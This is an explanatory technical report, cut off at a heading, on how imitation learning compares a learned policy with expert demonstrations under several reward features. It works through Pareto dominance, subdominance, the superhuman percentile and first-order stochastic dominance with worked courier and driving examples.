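# Pareto Dominance and Stochastic Dominance as Criteria for Comparing Policies under Multiple Reward Features

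## Policies, reward features and expert demonstrations

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of an expert doing it. For example, the expert might drive a car or land a simulated spacecraft, and the learner turns the recordings into a rule for acting in similar situations. Judging whether the learner matches or outperforms the expert is easy with a single agreed score. It is harder when several qualities of the behaviour matter and nobody has written down how the expert trades one against another. Pareto dominance and stochastic dominance are two criteria for comparing them without knowing these trade-offs. Economists used both before machine-learning researchers did.

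### The parts of the problem

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each situation. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour. The same policy can produce many different trajectories because both the rule and the world can involve chance. A demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produces and the learner sees. The imitator is the policy that the learner ends up with.

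The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. An imitation learner has at most the states, actions and probabilities, but not the rewards. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) use this difference to distinguish imitation learning from offline reinforcement learning, where the learner also works from recorded behaviour but knows the rewards.

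In place of the reward, the learner has features. A reward feature is a measured quantity of a trajectory of which more is better, and the feature vector $f(\xi) = (f_1(\xi), \dots, f_K(\xi))$ lists all $K$ of them for a trajectory $\xi$. Usually each entry is a sum over the steps of the run, sometimes with a discount that shrinks the later steps. A weighting $w$ is a list of non-negative numbers, one per feature, that turns the vector into a single reward:

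$$r_w(\xi) = w_1 f_1(\xi) + \dots + w_K f_K(\xi).$$

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which of two trajectories earns more reward, so we can scale the weights to sum to one. Syed and Schapire do this in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They also point out that using non-negative weights assumes we already know the "sign" of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad.

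If the sign of a feature's weight is in doubt, the designer can list the feature twice, once as measured and once multiplied by minus one. Syed and Schapire use this workaround to cover negative weights, and it does not harm their method. It is unsuitable for anyone who wants one policy to beat another on every feature, because a policy can be at least as good on both a quantity and its negative only if it matches the other policy exactly on that quantity.

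### Why nobody knows the weighting

Highway driving is the classic example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of the features a driver balances: keeping a safe following distance, maintaining a reasonable speed, staying far from pedestrians, not changing lanes too often, and perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane. Naming these features is much easier than weighting them. Abbeel and Ng can both drive, but neither believes they could confidently specify the weights. They report that in practice engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

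Weights can be hard to choose for other reasons too. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a public transport system that must keep down both travel times and pollution. If the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price moves daily, the right weighting changes with the price. If a committee sets the priorities, its members may disagree. People also find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives, which is a reasonable argument for collecting demonstrations instead of questionnaires.

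Inverse reinforcement learning is a large family of methods that infer the weights from the demonstrations, commonly assuming that one fixed weighting lies behind them all. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, think it more realistic to let each demonstration have its own weighting, because the demonstrator may be responding to information that the model leaves out. Shah and colleagues note that a demonstrator's standards can shift from one run to the next for reasons such as growing experience, fatigue or the weather.

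The demonstrations may also come from people who want different things. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which two people judge a simulated robot's routes. Both like short routes, but only one minds if the robot crosses certain grey regions. A weighting halfway between the two would describe neither person, so a comparison meant to respect every demonstration has to hold under each plausible weighting separately.

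### Pareto dominance between two vectors

Some comparisons need no weighting at all. If one trajectory is more punctual than another and also more comfortable, the trade-off between punctuality and comfort never comes up. Pareto dominance is the exact version of this thought. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, distinguish three grades of it. For two feature vectors $x$ and $y$:

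- $x$ weakly dominates $y$ if $x_k \ge y_k$ for every feature $k$;
- $x$ strictly dominates $y$ if, in addition, the two vectors are not equal, so that $x$ is higher on at least one feature;
- $x$ strongly dominates $y$ if $x_k > y_k$ for every feature $k$.

The vector (3,1) strictly dominates (3,0) but does not strongly dominate it, while (4,1) dominates (3,0) both strictly and strongly. Every vector weakly dominates itself. Neither (3,0) nor (0,3) dominates the other. Such pairs are common, and mathematicians call the relation a partial order because it leaves them unranked.

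Roijers and colleagues use "Pareto dominance" for the strict form, as do Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*. But Ziebart and colleagues use it for the weak form, which is what the unqualified term means in the rest of this report.

Although (3,1) strictly dominates (3,0), a person who cares only about the first feature, with weighting (1,0), gets a reward of 3 from both. Strict dominance therefore guarantees a strictly higher reward only when every weight is above zero. If weights can be zero, both weak and strict dominance guarantee only that the reward is at least as high under every weighting. Roijers and colleagues require positive weights in their linear weightings, while Syed and Schapire allow zeros.

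In this report, higher feature values are better. Much of the imitation literature instead measures costs, of which less is better. Two of the cost features that Shah and colleagues use for a simulated lunar lander, for example, are its sideways distance from the landing pad and its angular velocity. Tu and colleagues note that the choice makes no substantive difference, since minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative. Formulas published in costs stay in costs here and are marked "(in costs)", because their inequalities point the other way. For example, Ziebart and colleagues write the dominance of an imitator's trajectory $\xi$ over a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ as $f_k(\xi) \le f_k(\tilde\xi)$ for every $k$ (in costs).

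### The courier, and two questions about it

Suppose an expert courier carries passengers as well as parcels, and the company scores each trip as (punctuality, passenger comfort). Each trip is equally likely to be on time but rough, scoring (3,0), or late but smooth, scoring (0,3). The distribution of reward depends on the weighting as follows.

| Weighting (punctuality, comfort) | Reward of a (3,0) trip | Reward of a (0,3) trip | Distribution of the expert's reward |
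|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 or 0, each with probability 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 or 0, each with probability 1/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 for certain |

The first two rows have the same distribution, though the trips that are good under one weighting are bad under the other. In the third row, every trip earns the same reward. More generally, with weight $w$ on punctuality and $1-w$ on comfort, the two kinds of trip earn $3w$ and $3(1-w)$. The average reward in this example is therefore 1.5 for every $w$, but the distribution ranges from an equal chance of 0 or 3, when $w$ is 0 or 1, to a certain 1.5, when $w$ is 1/2.

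Now a learner watches the expert and produces a courier of its own. Two questions suggest themselves:

1. Is the learned courier better on every feature?
2. Is its distribution of reward better whatever the weighting?

In the second question, "better" means first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the learned courier's reward to be at least as likely as the expert's to reach any given threshold. Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) made this the basic aim of imitation, over a range of reward functions, in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*. They argue that imitators trained with the usual aim of matching or exceeding the expert on average fail to support demonstrations that differ in kind, and the courier's two sorts of trip differ in kind about as much as two features allow.

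The first question is ambiguous because the couriers can be compared by their averages or trip by trip. Suppose the learned courier scores (2,2) on every trip, while the expert's trips score (3,0) or (0,3) and average (1.5,1.5). The learned courier dominates the expert on averages, but not trip by trip, because (2,2) dominates neither (3,0) nor (0,3). To dominate every one of the expert's trips, the learned courier would need to score at least 3 on both features every time.

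Published work uses "Pareto dominance" in two senses. Roijers and colleagues and Michailidis and colleagues apply it to a policy's expected totals. Ziebart and colleagues apply it to single trajectories, and report the share of demonstrations that a behaviour dominates. Pareto dominance over every demonstration is a stronger condition than stochastic dominance across all weightings, which is in turn stronger than Pareto dominance of expected totals. The statement "the imitator Pareto dominates the expert" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether expected totals or single trajectories were compared.

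The right reading depends on who is affected by the results. Roijers and colleagues give an example with the same numbers as the courier's. One action leads to (3,0) or (0,3) with equal probability, the other always leads to (1,1), and the value of an outcome is the product of its two entries. Their version also includes repetition and discounting, which this calculation omits. A user who first averages each entry across runs and then multiplies gets 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for the gamble and 1 for the sure thing, and so prefers the gamble. A user who multiplies within each run and then averages gets 0 for the gamble, since every run has a zero in it, and still gets 1 for the sure thing, and so prefers the sure thing.

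They advise judging a policy by its average returns when the same user runs it many times and the returns add up, and by single runs when each run serves a different person. They give the example of a system that recommends drug treatments. A policy that gives one patient full relief with severe side effects, and the next patient neither, may look excellent on average even though both patients would have reason to be dissatisfied. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction with a power plant. Only total emissions matter under a yearly cap, but each day matters separately if the regulator fines the plant for every day it exceeds a limit.

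The flip comes from the multiplication. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that for a weighted sum, the order of the two steps does not affect the expected value. Under any weighting, the gamble is worth 1.5 on average and the sure (1,1) is worth 1. But a passenger who cares only about comfort, and finds anything below 1 unacceptable, has an acceptable ride on every (1,1) trip and on only half of the expert's. Single trips therefore matter to anyone with a threshold, even when rewards are linear. The second question concerns such thresholds.

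### What it means to certify something

Certifying a property of a policy here means showing that the criterion implies the property for every allowed weighting. Showing that the imitator does well under an estimate of the expert's weights is not enough, because the estimate may be wrong and there may be no single weighting to estimate.

Abbeel and Ng supply an early model of such a guarantee. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the average feature vector of a policy $\pi$, and suppose the learner finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose averages lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Then, for every weighting $w$,

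$$|w\cdot\mu(\hat\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\hat\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a list of non-negative weights that add up to one has length at most one. The expert's true weights are somewhere among the $w$'s, so the imitator's average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, even if the learner never finds out what those weights are.

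The guarantee covers only average reward. An imitator that exactly matches the courier's averages of (1.5,1.5) is guaranteed an average reward of 1.5 under every weighting. But for someone who cares only about punctuality, it might deliver a reward of 3 half the time, as the expert does, or never. Shah and colleagues object to matching averages for this reason, since the imitator then meets the demonstrator's standard only in expectation. Syed and Schapire object instead that the bound is two-sided, so the imitator cannot do much better than the expert.

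A policy can lack a certificate and still be better than the expert's under some weightings. Suppose the learned courier's trip has feature values (2,2) and an expert's trip has (3,0). With weight $w$ on punctuality, the learned courier's trip earns 2 and the expert's earns $3w$, so the learned courier's trip is better whenever $w$ is less than two thirds. Many customers would prefer it. But the allowed weightings include those above two thirds, and for customers with those weightings the expert's trip is better.

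## What Pareto dominance proves about a learned policy

### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about average reward rests on one fact: the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. If $\mu_k(\pi)$ is the entry for feature $k$ in the average feature vector $\mu(\pi)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}[r_w(\xi)] = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_k w_k f_k(\xi)\Big] = \sum_k w_k\,\mu_k(\pi) = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

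The $K$ averages therefore determine the policy's average reward under every weighting. If the imitator has the same averages as the expert, which machine-learning researchers call feature matching, it earns the same average reward, whatever weighting the expert uses. Because the averages are equal, this holds for negative weights too, so the learner need not know whether more of a feature is good or bad.

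Abbeel and Ng find a matching policy iteratively. The learner begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weighting under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for that weighting, and adds it to a collection. It stops when the widest margin is at most $\varepsilon$. No single policy in the collection may match the expert, so the imitator mixes them by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. For example, a courier who has one policy that always scores (3,0) and another that always scores (0,3) can choose between them with a fair coin and match the expert's averages of (1.5,1.5) exactly. The learner uses the weightings only to search for policies, and none of them need be the expert's.

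A policy that scores (1.5,1.5) on every trip would match as well as the coin toss. In the slides for their 2022 paper, Ziebart and colleagues list it as a limitation of feature matching that many policies satisfy the condition, which gives no reason to deploy one over another. Feature matching also excludes the better courier who scores (2,2) on every trip.

### Playing against the worst weighting

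Syed and Schapire replace matching with a two-player game. The learner picks a policy $\psi$, possibly a mixture, and an imagined opponent picks the weighting that makes it look worst beside the expert. The value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\;\min_{w}\;\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\,\big],$$

where $w$ ranges over the non-negative weightings that sum to one.

The opponent's best move is simple. Let $d_k = \mu_k(\psi)-\mu_k(\pi_E)$ be the learner's lead on feature $k$. Since the weights are non-negative and sum to one, $w\cdot d$ is a weighted average of the leads, and a weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest entry. The opponent reaches that entry by putting all the weight on one feature. Hence

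$$\min_w\, w\cdot d = \min_k\, d_k .$$

The result is at least zero exactly when every $d_k$ is at least zero, which is Pareto dominance of averages. The courier who scores (2,2) leads the expert by 0.5 on both features, so the guaranteed gain is 0.5 under every weighting, while the coin toss has a guaranteed gain of 0.

The learner can always reach zero. Copying the expert would do it, but Syed and Schapire allow the learner only mixtures of deterministic policies, and the expert may act at random. They instead use von Neumann's minmax theorem, by which the order of play does not change the value of a game like this one. If the opponent chooses a weighting first, the learner faces an ordinary decision problem with a known reward, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. That policy does at least as well as the expert under the opponent's weighting, so $v^*\ge 0$. A policy that Pareto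 dominates the expert on averages therefore always exists, though it may only tie.

Their algorithm finds one by keeping a weight for each feature. In each round, it computes a near-optimal policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares badly with the expert. It returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The average reward of this mixture is at least the expert's plus $v^*$, minus an error that shrinks with more rounds and more demonstrations.

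When $v^*$ is positive, the gain comes from knowing the signs of the features. Syed and Schapire can even run the algorithm without an expert by setting the expert's averages to zero, so that the learner maximises its lowest feature average. Listing a feature together with its negative, the workaround when its sign is uncertain, therefore forces $v^*$ to be zero.

Changing a feature's units can change which policy wins the game, because the game compares leads across features, but it cannot change which policies dominate the expert. A policy also scores above 0 only if it leads on every feature. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) therefore slightly overstates the guarantee when it describes Syed and Schapire's method as making every average at least as good as the demonstrations' and at least one strictly better. A courier with averages of (4,1.5) strictly dominates the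 expert, whose averages are (1.5,1.5), but the courier's smallest lead is 0, the same as for an exact copy of the expert, so the learner could return either if $v^*$ is 0.

### Dominating a single demonstration

Beating the average demonstration proves little when the demonstrations vary in quality. Suppose a good driver and a bad one demonstrate the same journey, and the features are two costs, delay and jerkiness. The good driver's costs are (2,2) and the bad driver's are (10,10), so the average is (6,6). An imitator with costs of (5,5) on every run dominates the average, but the good driver beats the imitator on both features. Ziebart and colleagues raise this objection both to matching averages and to outperforming them.

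Matching averages also fails when each demonstration has its own weighting. Suppose a courier who cares only about punctuality produced the (3,0) trip and one who cares only about comfort produced the (0,3) trip. Each earned a reward of 3 by their own weighting, but an imitator that matches the feature averages earns only 1.5 on average under either one. Feature matching guarantees equal reward only if one weighting applies to all the demonstrations.

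Theorem 1 of Ziebart and colleagues avoids both problems by comparing the imitator's trajectory $\xi$ with each demonstration $\tilde\xi_i$ separately. Let $w^{(i)}$ be the unknown, non-negative weights behind demonstration $i$. Then (in costs)

$$f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi_i)\ \text{for every } k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w^{(i)}\cdot f(\xi)\;\le\; w^{(i)}\cdot f(\tilde\xi_i).$$

The proof is to multiply both sides of $f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi_i)$ by a non-negative weight and add up the $K$ results, since both steps preserve the inequality. Ziebart and colleagues also assume that the features are non-negative, but this assumption is unnecessary.

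The learner does not need to estimate $w^{(i)}$. If a driver cares about speed on the way to a hospital and comfort on the way home, an imitator that dominates both demonstrations does at least as well as each one, judged by what the driver cared about on that trip.

The converse also holds if any non-negative weighting is possible. If the imitator does worse than the demonstration on feature $k$, a demonstrator who puts all the weight on $k$ would prefer the demonstration. So no condition weaker than Pareto dominance can give the same guarantee.

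### The superhuman percentile

One natural goal is for the imitator to dominate every demonstration, which requires it to do at least as well on each feature as the best demonstration on that feature. For example, if lower values are better and two demonstrations have feature values (2,5) and (5,2), the imitator needs (2,2) or better. A new demonstration can tighten this requirement but never loosen it. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the set of policies that qualify shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and can become empty.

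They therefore also count how many demonstrations a behaviour dominates. A behaviour $\xi$ is $\gamma$-superhuman if (in costs)

$$P\big(f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi)\ \text{for every } k\big)\ \ge\ \gamma,$$

where $\tilde\xi$ is a demonstration drawn at random from the population of human behaviour. The largest such $\gamma$ is the superhuman percentile. If it is 78%, then Theorem 1 applies to 78% of demonstrations. The other 22% are undecided: the imitator may still be cheaper for some of those demonstrators, depending on their weights. The percentile is thus a lower bound on the share of demonstrations that the imitator matches or beats by the demonstrator's own standard.

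Whether a percentile is high depends on how many humans could reach it. Memarrast and colleagues observe that if dominance has to be strict, at most a share $1-\gamma$ of the humans can be $\gamma$-superhuman themselves, so at most 22% of people could reach 78%. This is because some member of the group that reaches $\gamma$ dominates nobody else in the group. That person still dominates at least a share $\gamma$ of all the humans, and these must all be outside the group, which leaves at most $1-\gamma$ inside it.

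The real figure may be much lower, because people who make different trade-offs often don't dominate one another. Neither of the courier's two kinds of trip strictly dominates the other, so both have a strict percentile of zero. An imitator that dominated even a third of those trips would dominate more of them than any of the expert's own trips does. Shah and colleagues account for this by dividing the imitator's rate of dominance by the rate at which one randomly chosen demonstration dominates another.

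### Subdominance

The percentile is awkward to train for. It jumps when the imitator overtakes a demonstration on its last remaining feature and stays flat the rest of the time, so small adjustments to a policy usually give the learner no signal. Ziebart and colleagues replace it with a smoother quantity, subdominance, which measures how far the imitator is from beating a demonstration by a set margin. For feature $k$ (in costs),

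$$\mathrm{subdom}^k(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\big[\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)+\beta_k\big]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Machine-learning researchers call this shape a hinge. The slope $\alpha_k$ sets how fast the penalty grows as the imitator falls behind, and $\beta_k$ is the margin. For a positive slope, the penalty reaches zero once the imitator is cheaper by $\beta_k/\alpha_k$, so a steeper slope demands a smaller lead.

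The sum form combines the features by adding the $K$ penalties, and the maximum form keeps only the largest penalty. The table shows the result of each for an imitator with costs (2,5) when every slope and margin is 1.

| Demonstration's costs | Penalty on feature 1 | Penalty on feature 2 | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4) | $[2-3+1]_+=0$ | $[5-4+1]_+=2$ | 2 | 2 |
| (2,5) | $[2-2+1]_+=1$ | $[5-5+1]_+=1$ | 2 | 1 |
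| (3,6) | $[2-3+1]_+=0$ | $[5-6+1]_+=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| (10,10) | $[2-10+1]_+=0$ | $[5-10+1]_+=0$ | 0 | 0 |

The imitator dominates all but the first of these. It still incurs a penalty against (2,5), because it only ties that point and a tie leaves no margin. The sum form penalizes this tie as much as the failure to dominate (3,4), while the maximum form gives the two cases different penalties.

The bad demonstration at (10,10) has no effect on the total. If its costs rose to (100,100), its penalties would stay at zero, but the average used in feature matching would rise a lot. Subdominance minimisation therefore doesn't require anyone to identify and remove poor demonstrations. Only demonstrations that the imitator has not yet beaten by the margin affect training. Ziebart and colleagues call these the support vectors, by analogy with the support vector machine, a standard classification method.

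Subdominance also bounds the percentile. With the margins set to 1, any demonstration that the imitator fails to dominate has a penalty of at least 1 on some feature, so the share of such demonstrations in the training set is at most the average subdominance. In the table, the maximum form averages 0.75, which guarantees that the imitator dominates at least 25% of the demonstrations. It actually dominates 75%, so the bound can be loose. Extending the bound to new demonstrations requires a statistical argument about the sample.

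In their own method, Ziebart and colleagues fix the margins at 1 and learn the slopes and a set of cost weights. For each candidate set of weights, the learner computes the lowest-cost trajectory, measures its subdominance, and then raises the weights of the features on which that trajectory does not beat the demonstrations by enough. The learned weights are used to select a trajectory, and Theorem 1 does not require them to resemble any demonstrator's.

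They also define a relative form, which replaces the difference in costs with the proportional difference $f_k(\xi)/f_k(\tilde\xi)-1$. This is useful when tasks vary in size. For example, moving a cursor across a whole screen has a higher cost on every feature than moving it a short way, so a single margin on absolute differences is too tight for the long movement and too wide for the short one.

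### Subdominance as a worst case

Theorem 3 of Ziebart and colleagues connects subdominance to the game against an opponent. Define the imitator's suboptimality under weights $w$ as its extra cost relative to the demonstration, $\sum_k w_k\,(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi))$. Suppose that an opponent can choose each weight $w_k$ anywhere between 0 and $\alpha_k$. The opponent will set $w_k=\alpha_k$ on every feature where the imitator costs more and $w_k=0$ wherever it costs less. The extra cost is then

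$$\max_{0\le w_k\le\alpha_k}\ \sum_k w_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)=\sum_k\big[\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)\big]_+ ,$$

which is the sum form of subdominance with the margin set to zero. For costs of (2,5) against (3,4) and slopes of 1, the opponent ignores the first feature, puts full weight on the second, and gets an extra cost of 1.

Syed and Schapire's opponent has to choose one weighting for the whole set of demonstrations. Under subdominance, the opponent chooses a new weighting for each demonstration, so a lead over one cannot make up for a deficit against another. For example, suppose the imitator has costs (5,5), the good driver (2,2) and the bad driver (10,10). The imitator beats the drivers' average of (6,6) by 1 under every weighting that sums to one. But with slopes of 1 and no margin, its subdominance is 6 against the good driver and 0 against the bad one,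 an average of 3. It could reduce that average to 0 by matching the good driver's costs.

Subdominance also differs from an ordinary measure of distance. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the distance between the two feature vectors, measured as a weighted sum of absolute differences, equals the demonstration's suboptimality relative to the imitator plus twice the subdominance. The imitator at (5,5) is at a distance of 10 from the bad driver, and all of that distance is the bad driver's suboptimality, so a learner would have to drive worse to reduce it.

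### What minimising it achieves in the ideal case

When an easier goal replaces the original, the learner might minimise the substitute perfectly and still miss the original goal. A substitute is Fisher consistent if this cannot happen under ideal conditions, where the learner has the whole population of demonstrations and no limits on what it can fit.

Some earlier methods lack this property. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of maximum margin planning, which also uses a margin to learn costs. If a demonstrator takes one action 40% of the time and each of two others 30% of the time, maximum margin planning minimizes its loss by giving all three a cost of zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer the most common action.

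Theorem 8 of Ziebart and colleagues establishes Fisher consistency for the maximum form of subdominance, which means that under ideal conditions, minimising it yields a behaviour with the highest achievable superhuman percentile. One of these conditions, "complete flexibility", lets the learner rescale each feature, but only with a strictly increasing function, so that the same behaviours still dominate the same others. Without this restriction, a learner could redefine the features to make any behaviour dominate all others.

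The proof uses that freedom to turn subdominance into a count. For each feature, the learner stretches the scale above the imitator's cost until every demonstration with a higher cost is beyond the margin, and compresses the scale below it until demonstrations with a lower cost are only slightly better than the imitator. Each dominated demonstration then adds 0 to the total, and every other demonstration adds 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. Minimising the total therefore minimises the number of demonstrations that the imitator fails to dominate.

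For the sum form, the theorem instead shows that minimising it maximises the total, over the features, of the share of demonstrations that the imitator matches or beats on each feature. Suppose one imitator beats 90% of demonstrations on each of two features but falls short of different demonstrations on each. Its total is 180%, but it dominates only 80% of demonstrations. Another imitator that beats the same 85% on both features has a total of 170% and dominates 85%. The sum form favours the first imitator, although the second has the higher percentile. Ziebart and colleagues used the sum form in their own experiment, so Theorem 8 would not guarantee the highest percentile there even under ideal conditions.

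### Behaviour the demonstrator would accept

Shah and colleagues interpret dominance in terms of what people find acceptable. They start from satisficing, Herbert Simon's theory that people facing a hard decision look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. In their model, an aspiration consists of a weighting $w$ and a threshold $\nu$, and a trajectory meets it if $w\cdot f(\xi)<\nu$. A demonstrator can have several aspirations at once, and the learner doesn't know any of them.

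Their Theorem 2 shows that if the imitator's trajectory has zero subdominance against a demonstration for some set of positive slopes, it meets every aspiration about whole trajectories behind that demonstration. Because the slopes can be arbitrarily steep, the condition only requires the imitator to have a lower cost than the demonstration on every feature, by any margin. The imitator's total cost is then no higher than the demonstration's under any non-negative weighting, so if the demonstration's cost was below the threshold, the imitator's is too.

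That last step assumes, as satisficing theory does, that demonstrators find their own behaviour acceptable. Someone who crashed a simulated lunar lander and was annoyed about it has given a demonstration that falls below their own threshold, so an imitator could dominate it and still be unacceptable to them.

The guarantee does not require costs to be linear in the features as measured. Suppose a demonstrator hardly minds a landing one metre from the pad but strongly dislikes one at ten metres, so that the cost grows with the square of the distance. If the imitator lands closer than the demonstrator did, its squared distance is smaller too. The same holds for any transformation $g_k$ that never decreases as the feature increases, because

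$$f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi)\ \Longrightarrow\ g_k\big(f_k(\xi)\big)\le g_k\big(f_k(\tilde\xi)\big),$$

and the weighted sum then works exactly as in Theorem 1. The learner need not know which transformation the demonstrator has in mind.

Guarantees about averages do not carry over under such transformations. If an expert always lands 5 metres away and an imitator lands equally often at 0 and at 10, both average 5 metres. But the expert's average squared distance is 25 and the imitator's is 50.

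Dominance on totals also does not account for how each feature's total is spread over the run. Suppose the demonstration has a jerkiness of 1 in the first half and 9 in the second, while the imitator has 5 and then 4. The imitator has the lower total, 9 against 10, but a passenger who cannot tolerate more than 2 in the first half would reject it. Shah and colleagues allow for limits like this by also comparing short stretches of the two trajectories, which they call snippets.

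### When chance affects the outcome

Ziebart and colleagues derive their results for deterministic worlds, in which the same actions always have the same consequences. A policy that does not randomise then produces one trajectory per task, so if it dominates a demonstration once, it does so every time. In a random world, the same policy might dominate a demonstration on one run but not on another.

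Their appendix deals with this by replacing each trajectory's features with their expected values. The imitator's averages must then dominate each demonstrator's averages. This is still more demanding than Syed and Schapire's criterion, which pools all the demonstrators, and each demonstrator may still have a separate weighting. But Theorem 1's conclusion then covers only average cost, not single runs, thresholds, squared distances or other curved transformations. The learner also needs several runs by the same demonstrator to estimate the averages. Ziebart and colleagues leave the case of a single run per demonstrator to future work.

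Shah and colleagues calculate the subdominance of each run that the imitator produces, and then average. They apply the hinge before averaging, so a good run cannot cancel a bad one. Suppose that there is one cost feature, the demonstration costs 5, and the imitator costs 0 or 8 with equal probability. With slope and margin both 1, the imitator's average cost of 4 gives a subdominance of $[4-5+1]_+=0$, the best possible value, even though half the imitator's runs are worse than the demonstration. Calculating subdominance for each run gives 0 and $[8-5+1]_+=4$, for an average of 2.

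Luck can affect comparisons between single runs. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) divides the total reward of a run into the policy's average, the effect of the actions taken and the effect of chance. Cost features are also totals over a run, so a demonstration can have low costs because of the demonstrator's skill or because of chance. The learner can copy only the skill, so there may be no policy that can reliably dominate a very lucky demonstration.

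Subdominance minimisation is particularly vulnerable to this because it concentrates on the demonstrations that are hardest to beat, and when outcomes are random, some of those will be the luckiest ones. This focus makes bad demonstrations harmless, but it also gives lucky ones extra influence.

When Shah and colleagues train by running the imitator in a simulator, they at least avoid one mistake that luck causes in other methods. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes this mistake in methods that learn which actions accompany a given total reward in recorded runs. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles. A third of the runs that earned 1 did so through a gamble that succeeded, so a policy cloned from those runs gambles a third of the time. Shah and colleagues score the runs the imitator actually produces, so a failed gamble adds to the penalty.

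Even so, luck can hide a real improvement. Suppose that red lights add six minutes to half of all trips, regardless of the courier. The expert is 4 minutes late with green lights and 10 with red. An imitator that saves three minutes on every trip is 1 or 7 minutes late. When a random imitator trip is compared with a random demonstration, the imitator is at least as fast unless it met red lights and the expert met green, so it dominates 75% of the time. A new trip by the expert also does at least as well as a random demonstration 75% of the time, counting ties. The superhuman percentile therefore doesn't reflect the three minutes saved, although the imitator is at least as likely as the expert to arrive within any given delay.

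## What stochastic dominance across all weightings proves

An imitator courier that is three minutes faster than the expert on every trip can have a superhuman percentile no higher than the expert's own, because the percentile compares single trips drawn at random. Stochastic dominance compares the whole distributions of trip times, and by that criterion the imitator is clearly better.

### One reward, three equivalent tests

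Fix one weighting and write $R_I$ and $R_E$ for the imitator's and the expert's reward on a random run. The imitator first-order dominates the expert if

$$P(R_I\ge t)\ \ge\ P(R_E\ge t)\quad\text{for every threshold } t.$$

In the example, the reward is minus the delay. The imitator is 1 or 7 minutes late and the expert is 4 or 10 minutes late, each with probability 1/2. Their chances of meeting a given limit on the delay are as follows.

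| Longest acceptable delay | Imitator meets it | Expert meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 7 minutes | 100% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 100% |

For any limit, the imitator's trip is at least as likely to meet it as the expert's, so a passenger who only cares whether the trip meets that limit has no reason to prefer the expert.

A second test for first-order dominance compares quantiles. The $p$-quantile $Q(p)$ is the lowest reward $r$ such that at least a share $p$ of runs earn $r$ or less. First-order dominance holds exactly when $Q_I(p)\ge Q_E(p)$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) introduces it this way. In the example, the imitator leads by three minutes at every quantile.

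The remaining test uses utility functions, which turn a reward into a measure of how much somebody values it. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra (2008), in *A Cutting Surface Method for Uncertain Linear Programs with Polyhedral Stochastic Dominance*, note that first-order dominance corresponds to

$$\mathbb{E}[u(R_I)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[u(R_E)]$$

for every function $u$ that never decreases and for which both averages exist.

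The three conditions are equivalent. If the imitator is at least as likely as the other policy to reach every threshold, each of its quantiles is at least as high. If we then draw $p$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and give each policy its own $p$-quantile as its reward, each policy's reward distribution is unchanged. The imitator's reward is at least as high on every draw, so its average utility is at least as high for any increasing $u$. When $u$ is 1 for rewards of at least $t$ and 0 otherwise, average utility is the probability of reaching $t$, so the imitator is at least as likely to reach every threshold.

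Taking $u(r)=r$ shows that first-order dominance implies at least as high an average reward. A guarantee about averages can fail, for example, when it is proved for minus a distance but the demonstrator's real reward is minus the squared distance. First-order dominance on minus the distance still implies first-order dominance on minus the squared distance, because the second increases with the first.

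A learner that can copy the expert can always meet this criterion, because a copy ties with the expert at every threshold. However, there may be no policy that dominates every demonstration.

### What second-order dominance adds for the risk-averse

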